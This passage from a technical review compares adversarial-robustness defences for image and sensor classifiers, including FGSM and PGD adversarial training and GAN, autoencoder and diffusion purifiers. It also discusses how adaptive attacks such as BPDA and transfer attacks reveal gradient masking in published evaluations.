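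| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | Basic iterative method | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| FGSM training | 91 | 91 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-step training | 87 | 52 | 32 | 48 | 42 |
| Ordinary training + PixelDefend | 85 | 46 | 46 | 80 | 78 |
| FGSM training + PixelDefend | 88 | 68 | 69 | 85 | 84 |

The FGSM-trained network shows typical catastrophic overfitting, with almost perfect resistance to FGSM and almost none to the other attacks. Even at a perturbation budget of 2/255, it kept only 24% accuracy under the basic iterative method, compared with 74% for multi-step training. FGSM training normally works at budgets that small, so this network probably overfitted while training at a larger one.

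PixelDefend beats multi-step training in three of the four attack columns, but the attacks on it were less well informed. They used the classifier's gradients and ignored the purifier, so they accounted for the whole multi-step network but only part of PixelDefend. Song and colleagues also tried the basic iterative method on the purifier and classifier together. It took about ten hours for 100 images and returned them unchanged because the gradients vanished, so its failure is not evidence that PixelDefend is robust.

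In the last row of the table, FGSM training alone kept 7% accuracy against the basic iterative method and PixelDefend alone kept 46%, but together they kept 69%. Song and colleagues suggest that purified images still contain some perturbation, which an adversarially trained network tolerates better. A collapsed network could still be useful if the purifier reduces perturbations to a size the network can handle.

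### The image-reconstruction study

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial example defense based on image reconstruction*, also compared a purifier with single-step and multi-step training. Their method reduces the number of brightness levels in an image, which removes part of the perturbation, and then a super-resolution network restores the lost detail. The developer trains this network partly on FGSM examples. At the stronger of two attack settings on Fashion-MNIST, they report:

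| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | Basic iterative method | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | 93 | 85 | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| Multi-step training | 91 | 79 | 63 | 72 | 70 |
| Image reconstruction | 89 | 86 | 86 | 89 | 89 |

The first two rows add no new evidence, because every figure that Zhang and colleagues give for FGSM and multi-step training, at both attack strengths, is identical to one in Song and colleagues' study from four years earlier. Their figures for PixelDefend, listed under ResNet-50, also match Song and colleagues' results for a different architecture, VGG, except under DeepFool. Zhang and colleagues probably copied the baselines instead of retraining them. The two studies therefore contain only one test of FGSM training, in which the FGSM-trained baseline failed against multi-step attacks.

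The reconstruction method did less well on CIFAR-10, even though the attacks again targeted only the classifier. A ResNet-50 protected by this method kept 59% accuracy under the basic iterative method at ε = 0.005, or about 1.3/255. Song and colleagues' multi-step network kept 74% under a larger perturbation, 2/255, when the attack targeted the complete model. The networks differed, so the size of the gap means little, but the reconstruction method's advantage on clothing images did not carry over to photographs.

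### When a GAN generates the attack

An attacker can also use a GAN. AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) describe in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trains a generator G to produce a perturbation from an image in one pass. Its loss is

L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)].

The first term rewards fooling the target classifier, the second rewards images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones, and the third penalises perturbations longer than c. Once trained, the generator makes 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation attack.

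Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN against three kinds of adversarial training. One was Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training, an early fix for FGSM training that adds FGSM examples made on other, normally trained networks. The attacker did not know about the defences and trained the generator on an undefended network of the same architecture. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

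| AdvGAN's success rate (%) | FGSM training | Ensemble training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first network | 8.0 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| MNIST, second network | 7.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| MNIST, third network | 18.7 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 16.0 | 14.3 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 14.3 | 13.9 | 20.8 |

AdvGAN succeeded more often than FGSM or the optimisation attack in fourteen of these fifteen cases, but its success rates were still low. All three defences work fairly well against an attacker who doesn't know about them. Ensemble training did better than plain FGSM training on every network.

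On CIFAR-10, PGD training looks like the weakest defence, which contradicts the results of direct attacks. This is probably because PGD training lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' standard-width networks misclassified about 21% of clean images after PGD training and 13% after FGSM training. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, transferred FGSM examples succeeded 22.8% of the time against the PGD-trained ResNet and 13.1% against the FGSM-trained one. If these rates include images that the networks would have misclassified anyway, the attacks caused very few additional errors, and the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy.

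In one other test, AdvGAN directly attacked a defended model, Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST model trained with PGD. It reduced the model's accuracy to 88.9%, compared with 93.7% for the PGD attack and 95.2% for FGSM. Mądry and colleagues had measured a similar accuracy, 89.3%, with a more thorough PGD attack on their own MNIST network. AdvGAN's generator was fast, but apparently not much stronger than a well-run gradient attack.

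Xiao and colleagues did not test any GAN defences. Generator-based training seems to be particularly weak against attacks like AdvGAN, even though the classifier has already learned to resist a generator. Lee, Han and Lee's *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (2017) and a version with an added discriminator can match or beat PGD training against other kinds of attack, but not against attacks that a GAN generates. The added discriminator helps only against attacks that do not use a GAN. FGSM training is weak across a range of attacks in the same comparison. A faster form of adversarial training saves much of PGD's time but gives less robustness.

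Wang and Yu's method had a similar weakness, since a newly trained generator lowered the accuracy of their generator-trained classifier far more than that of a PGD-trained one. PGD searches for a perturbation separately for each image, so its training examples depend less on the patterns produced by one network.

### Sensor data from buildings

*ADS Guard* (Chaudhari, Xiao and Sun, 2026) compares a purifier with FGSM and PGD training outside image classification, using networks trained to detect whether rooms are occupied from readings such as temperature, light and carbon dioxide. The purifier is an autoencoder, not a GAN, and learns to give clean readings and FGSM examples similar internal representations. The comparison covers three datasets and five architectures.

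PGD training consistently gave better robustness than FGSM training, so Chaudhari and colleagues report figures only for PGD. How well the FGSM-trained networks worked is therefore unclear, and the study included no repaired single-step method. It did include an adaptive attacker, who computes gradients through the purifier and the classifier together. Averaged over the five architectures, the results under PGD were:

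| Mean accuracy (%) | No defence | Purifier, attacker ignores it | Purifier, adaptive attacker | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Occupancy | 75.4 | 87.4 | 84.3 | 94.7 |
| Room Occupancy | 88.2 | 95.3 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| Building59 | 34.5 | 50.0 | 36.1 | 49.6 |

The budgets were 0.3 standard deviations of each sensor reading for the first two datasets and 0.2 for Building59, which has three occupancy levels instead of two.

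Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that their purifier is competitive with adversarial training, but they base the comparison on an attacker who ignores the purifier. Against that attacker, the purifier outperforms adversarial training in four of the fifteen pairings of dataset and architecture. Against the adaptive attacker it does so in none, and on two of the datasets it is hardly better than no defence. Longer attacks may explain some of the difference, since some of the stronger tests used 20 steps instead of five.

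Accuracy also makes the Room Occupancy results look better than they are. The precision and recall reported for one of the networks imply that the rooms were occupied only about 7% of the time, so a detector that always output "empty" would be about 93% accurate, which is higher than the 88.6% average under the adaptive attack. For the same network, the purifier lowered the share of occupied periods detected under ordinary PGD from 93.0% to 81.7%. An operator who relies on the system to notice intruders would be better off without the purifier in that case.

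### The missing comparison with repaired FGSM training

None of these studies tests a GAN defence against a repaired single-step method such as random-start FGSM or N-FGSM. Most of them predate those methods, and Xiao and colleagues included ensemble training but no GAN defence. The only comparison available is across separate studies, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | Attack | Accuracy (%) |
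|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM training | 50-step PGD, ten restarts | 46.1 |
| N-FGSM training | AutoAttack | 47.8 |
| LIET, single-step training | AutoAttack | 50.0 |
| Wang and Yu's generator, standard network | 10-step PGD | 44.3 |
| Wang and Yu's generator, wide network | 10-step PGD | 49.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues' gradient-based generator | 100-step PGD | 45.6 |

The networks and training schedules differ, so gaps of a few points are not meaningful. But the repaired single-step methods reached accuracy similar to that of the generators, mostly under stronger attacks. *Design and evaluation of GAN-based models for adversarial training robustness in deep learning* also reports around 45% for generator-based training under PGD at 8/255, and 60% under an ℓ2 attack. Both figures are so close to Zhao and colleagues' results that the two papers probably describe the same experiments and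 should not count as independent evidence.

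## Whether the GAN defences' advantage survives attacks designed for them

Most of the purifiers' high scores come from attacks that either did not account for the purifier or could not get a useful gradient through it. When researchers designed attacks specifically for the purifiers, MagNet and APE-GAN lost almost all their robustness, and Defense-GAN lost nearly half its accuracy. Generator-based training mostly avoids this problem because its deployed model is an ordinary classifier, which PGD can attack directly.

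### How a search hides the gradient

In Defense-GAN, the classifier receives G(z*) instead of the incoming image x. A gradient attack therefore has to work out how each pixel of x affects z*, which is the result of L search steps of size η:

z_{t+1} = z_t − η∇_z‖G(z_t) − x‖₂².

Backpropagation treats this loop as a very deep network. Each step multiplies earlier changes in z by some factor. Over 200 steps, a factor of 0.95 shrinks a change to about 0.00004 of its size, while a factor of 1.05 enlarges it about 17,000 times. A real generator can have factors of both kinds, so a few unstable directions may dominate the gradient. The search also keeps the best result from R random starts, so its output can jump when a different start gives the best result.

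None of this removes the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more secure than an equally robust one that takes one second.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack has failed. One is that it doesn't always succeed even with no limit on perturbation size, since it could then turn the image into one of another class. Defense-GAN's developers ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through the whole search with no such limit. According to Athalye and colleagues, it fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. The high accuracy in that test is therefore weak evidence that Defense-GAN is robust.

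### Substituting a gradient

Suppose a purifier rounds each pixel value to the nearest 0.1. Values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the slope is zero and a gradient attack has nothing to follow. Over longer distances, however, the output rises about as fast as the input, and 0.56 becomes 0.6. An evaluator can run the real purifier forwards but treat it as having a slope of 1 when computing the gradient. If g is the purifier and f is the classifier's loss, the approximation is

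∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Athalye and colleagues call the general technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The identity function is a reasonable substitute for the purifier because a purifier is supposed to return nearly the same picture it receives. Each step is slightly wrong, but many steps together still tend to raise the loss. If the purifier is random, the evaluator also averages the gradient over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation.

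An attack designed for PixelDefend, the purifier that changes pixels one at a time, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 46% to 9% at a budget of about 8/255. Placing PixelDefend in front of a PGD-trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust. The large gain reported from combining PixelDefend with FGSM training may therefore also have come from testing it with attacks that ignored the purifier.

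### Adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs

Defense-GAN assumes that an image its generator can produce is safe to classify. Athalye and colleagues tested this on MNIST by searching over the generator's inputs for a z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where the first term keeps the generated image close to the original and the second rewards a wrong classification. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so the long loop is no obstacle.

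The attack always succeeded. The resulting images were on average 1.46 times as far from the originals as adversarial examples for an undefended classifier (an ℓ2 distance of about 2.1 instead of 1.45). A perfect search would return these images unchanged, so an ideal version of Defense-GAN would have 0% accuracy against this attack. Ilyas and colleagues, who had independently developed a nearly identical defence, found the same weakness.

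The real Defense-GAN resisted these images because its search is imperfect and tended to settle on a different image even when the generator could produce the input exactly. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real search with BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55%, compared with 92% to 99% in the developers' own Carlini-Wagner tests.

The successful perturbations had an ℓ2 length of at most about 4.0 (0.0051 per pixel × 784 pixels). An FGSM attack with ε = 0.3 can reach 8.4 (0.3 × 28), so these perturbations were not unusually large overall, though they may have changed some pixels by more than 0.3.

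Some of the remaining 55% therefore seems to depend on the search's errors. A developer would normally want to fix those errors, but doing so would make Defense-GAN more like the ideal version, which fails completely.

### Comparing 55% with 47%

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the same 2018 conference, including Defense-GAN. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. PGD training, one of the two that did not rely on masked gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, and the attacks did not invalidate its developers' claims.

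These figures don't show that Defense-GAN is more robust than PGD training. The 55% is for handwritten digits (MNIST) under an ℓ2 attack, and the 47% is for colour photographs under an ℓ∞ attack. MNIST is much easier, and Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept 89.3% accuracy on it, though under an ℓ∞ attack.

Defense-GAN has no corresponding CIFAR-10 figure. Athalye and colleagues wrote in an early version of their paper that it was not effective on that dataset, but in the final version they wrote only that its developers had not argued it was secure there. Zhang and colleagues' later result of 9.6% under FGSM supports the claim in the early version.

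The gap between a defence's reported accuracy and its accuracy under attacks designed for it is a better guide to whether its original evaluation was reliable. Defense-GAN lost about 40 percentage points, while PGD training's results held up. But usable gradients alone do not make a model robust. Cascade adversarial training, the other defence that has them, trained its final model on single-step examples and kept only about 15% accuracy at half the perturbation budget, where PGD training keeps over 70%.

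### MagNet and APE-GAN

One-pass purifiers lack the long loop that can make other purifiers harder to attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked APE-GAN by applying their standard ℓ2 attack to the generator and classifier together. Like MagNet's developers, they assumed that an attacker of MagNet knew the classifier but not the purifier's weights. They trained their own autoencoders, found perturbations that worked against all of them, and transferred these perturbations to the defender's autoencoder.

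| Defence and dataset | Attack success (%) | Mean ℓ2 perturbation, undefended | Mean ℓ2 perturbation, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet, MNIST | 99 | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN, MNIST | 100 | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

When the same type of attack left out the purifier, APE-GAN had an error rate of only 1.5% on MNIST. When the attack included the purifier, it always succeeded, with perturbations only 6% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. On CIFAR-10 the perturbations had to be 67% larger, so APE-GAN made attacks somewhat harder there, but very small perturbations were enough to fool the undefended network.

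APE-GAN could make the damage worse. Carlini and Wagner found that its cleaned images were about a third further from the originals than the attacked images were. The perturbation fooled the generator as well as the classifier, and cleaning made faint lines in the attacked digits more pronounced.

### A better gradient through the search

BPDA is an approximation, so 55% is an upper bound on Defense-GAN's robustness to perturbations of that size. The identity substitute assumes that an attacked image lies close to an image the generator can produce. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) point out in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* that this assumption fails when the generator is weak.

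Their attack first runs the search to its end, then moves back a few steps and repeats only that short final stretch. Backpropagating through about five steps avoids most of the trouble with a long loop, but still captures how the result depends on the image. They compared the two attacks on Defense-GAN with generators that had different numbers of inputs, d:

| Mean ℓ2 perturbation on MNIST | d = 8 | d = 16 | d = 32 |
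|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 11.60 | 9.24 | 7.13 |
| Chen and colleagues' attack | 5.76 | 5.64 | 5.57 |

Pixels here range from −1 to 1, so distances are twice what they would be on a 0-to-1 scale. Under BPDA, Defense-GAN seems much more robust with the smallest generator, but nearly all of that advantage disappears when the attack uses the better gradient. Athalye and colleagues used a larger generator, which Chen and colleagues give as a likely reason BPDA worked well in that study. The 55% that Athalye and colleagues reported may therefore be less inflated than the results for small generators.

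Chen and colleagues also found that many of the generator's outputs for attacked images were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class. They conclude that the generator's input space has "holes", regions that produce unrealistic images, and that attacks can steer the search for an input z into them. Penalising unusual values of z did not solve the problem.

A more powerful generator may not help either. Chen and colleagues also attacked a defence called Analysis by Synthesis, which trains a separate generative model for each class and picks the class whose model reconstructs the image best. As the number of inputs to each model rose from 8 to 32, the perturbation needed to fool the defence fell from 4.85 to 3.90. With more inputs, the model for one digit became flexible enough to reconstruct another digit.

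Even so, Chen and colleagues report that both defences gave protection comparable to adversarial training. This is the best evidence for Defense-GAN under a well-designed attack, but it comes from small tests, with two classes at a time (3s against 5s, or planes against horses) and accuracy curves based on 100 images. The results show that the purifier can provide some real robustness on easy tasks, but not that its lead over FGSM training would hold on a full dataset.

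### Thirteen more defences

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences and, using existing techniques, reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the reported figure. The developers had often tested with an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting the attack to their own.

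Defense-GAN was not among the thirteen defences reviewed, so the review provides no new evidence about its accuracy. It does, however, give readers reason to place less trust in adaptive tests run by a defence's own developers. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which also limits what a fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack can establish about a purifier.

The researchers were testing the defences' evaluations and did not try to reduce every model's accuracy to 0%. They do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless, but most of the defences did not increase robustness even partially. Several combined a new component with adversarial training and ended up less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

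### Attackers who know less

An operator might still accept a defence that fails against a fully informed attacker if it stops attackers who know less, since many attackers in practice will not have the model's weights. The best attack that Athalye and colleagues ran on the real Defense-GAN also failed more often than it succeeded.

The MagNet result already weakens the second argument, because that attacker did not have the purifier's weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) provides a broader test, attacking nine recent defences without using any of their weights. The strongest attacker in the study trains a substitute model on the original training images, using the defended model's labels for them. It then creates adversarial examples on the substitute with six standard methods and uses them against the defended model. The substitute therefore imitates the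 whole defence, including any purifier.

Mahmood and colleagues measured how many percentage points of accuracy each defence gained over an undefended network under the same attack. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST. The defences that did better had drawbacks. One that combines eight classifiers and rejects images when they disagree gained up to 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 but lost 17 points of accuracy on clean images.

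ComDefend, which uses autoencoders to compress and rebuild each image, was the defence most similar to a GAN purifier. On CIFAR-10 it did about as well as no defence, and sometimes slightly worse. On Fashion-MNIST its average gain was 8.84 points. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that this gain may come partly from having more layers, since deeper networks can be harder to attack by transfer. They ask whether a larger ordinary classifier would do as well. The same question applies to GAN purifiers, which also add layers. A fair test would compare a purifier with a classifier that is larger by the same amount.

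Mahmood and colleagues did not test Defense-GAN, and they left out adversarial training to isolate the effect of each defence, so we cannot use their results to rank a GAN purifier against FGSM training. The results do show that hiding the weights is not enough to make a typical new defence effective.

### Diffusion purifiers under stronger tests

The same problem is more severe when evaluating diffusion purifiers. Backpropagating through many denoising steps can take more memory than a GPU has, so DiffPure's developers approximated the gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes the exact gradient using memory that does not grow with the number of steps. Like Nguyen and colleagues, the paper warns that approximate gradients can overstate robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025)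 also reports that later experiments found the gains originally reported to be overestimated.

Attacks on purifiers that run an optimisation inside each prediction need particular care. *TARO* (2026) points out that an attack is not truly white-box if its code treats the inner gradient as a constant. In Defense-GAN, for example, the image x enters the search only through the gradient ∇_z‖G(z) − x‖₂². If the code treats that gradient as fixed, the search's result z* no longer appears to depend on x, and the attack receives a gradient of exactly zero.

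Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define. If a purifier leads to the right answer on 90% of runs for an attacked image, its average accuracy on that image is 90%, but an attacker who can submit the image 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one error. Athalye and colleagues also tested two randomised defences under a rule much more favourable to the defender, counting an attack as successful only if all ten runs were wrong. Researchers still disagree about how to treat this randomness, so two accuracy figures may not be comparable even with the same budget.

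### Transfer from one purifier to another

An attacker may not need to know which purifier a system uses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples on a small diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps and tested them on eight other purifiers. All of them fed the same undefended ResNet-50. The attacks used ImageNet-style pictures and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

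| Attack success (%) | PGD on the classifier alone | Small purifier, identity gradient | Small purifier, its own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian filter | 32.8 | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG compression | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 48.6 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 15.8 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 22.6 | 69.6 |
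| SSNI | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |

The last five are diffusion purifiers. They look excellent against ordinary PGD, but the transferred attack, which had no access to them, succeeded 58% to 91% of the time. These rates slightly overstate the attack's effect, because the purifiers caused errors on 2% to 13% of the images even without an attack.

Attacks using the identity gradient, which had worked on PixelDefend, were much weaker against most of the diffusion purifiers. Wang and colleagues explain that these purifiers make substantial, structured changes even to clean images, so the identity function approximates them poorly. A low success rate with BPDA is therefore not good evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust. The choice of substitute purifier also mattered. Adversarial examples made on a mean filter succeeded only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure.

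The same study includes a rough comparison with adversarial training. White-box PGD at 4/255 succeeded on 32.2% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and on 14% to 42% against three other adversarially trained networks. Every purifier did worse than these networks under a transferred attack. The comparison uses only images that the networks classified correctly before the attack, so it leaves out the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. The attack on the adversarially trained networks also ran for 10 steps instead of 40, so their true robustness is probably somewhat lower than measured.

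The attacker in the purifier tests knew the classifier, which matters because examples made on one network may not fool another. PGD examples made on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled three other undefended architectures only 2.8% of the time at 4/255. Keeping the classifier secret can therefore help a defender, but this doesn't require a purifier. Secrecy is also less reliable at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, PGD examples made on an adversarially trained transformer fooled undefended networks 78.5% of the time.

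Wang and colleagues list Defense-GAN and APE-GAN among existing purifiers but did not test either. It is still unknown whether attacks transfer as easily between GAN purifiers, but it is plausible because MagNet failed against attacks built on the attacker's own copies of it.

### Compression and realistic detail

A purifier can also work by compressing an image and rebuilding it in one pass. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested several such models on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They attacked each one with its own gradient and with the gradient of a substitute network trained to imitate it. At 4/255, with ten PGD steps, the results included:

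| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Purifier's own gradient | Substitute network's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 78.8 | 1.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 11.8 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 16.3 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 35.9 | 47.6 |

Hyperprior is a particularly clear case of gradient masking. The attack did no damage when it used Hyperprior's own gradient, and replacing that gradient with random noise made almost no difference. With the substitute gradient, accuracy fell to 1%.

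HiFiC and the high-realism version of CRDR are trained to fill in natural-looking detail, and HiFiC uses a GAN to do it. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic detail gives real protection because it covers the perturbation without creating artefacts that confuse the classifier. In support, the attack using CRDR's own gradient was stronger than the attack using the substitute, whereas the substitute gave the stronger attack on Hyperprior.

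But ten attack steps were far too few. With 400 steps, high-realism CRDR kept 19.2% accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 and 6.5% at 8/255. The low-realism version kept only 7.7% and 1.5%, so realism does seem to help. The loss surface was also much more irregular with CRDR than without it, so a better attack might lower these figures further.

After 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy also falls below the 28.0% that Räber and colleagues list at 4/255 for Wong and colleagues' random-start FGSM training. CRDR's ten-step accuracy of 35.9% was above that figure and the 33.2% listed for another adversarially trained network, but below the 38.7% and 42.2% listed for two diffusion purifiers. The FGSM-trained network might also lose some accuracy under a longer attack, though probably less than CRDR, as is usual for PGD-trained networks. Lee and Kim had tested their purifier, which scored the 42.2%,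 only with the attack that broke DiffPure. In Räber and colleagues' own small test, PGD at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to about 20%.

CRDR took 1.5 seconds to process 100 images on an RTX 3090, while Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier took more than an hour and the classifier alone took half a second. But when Räber and colleagues added CRDR to eleven leading adversarially trained models, which were already robust, it lowered the accuracy of every one.
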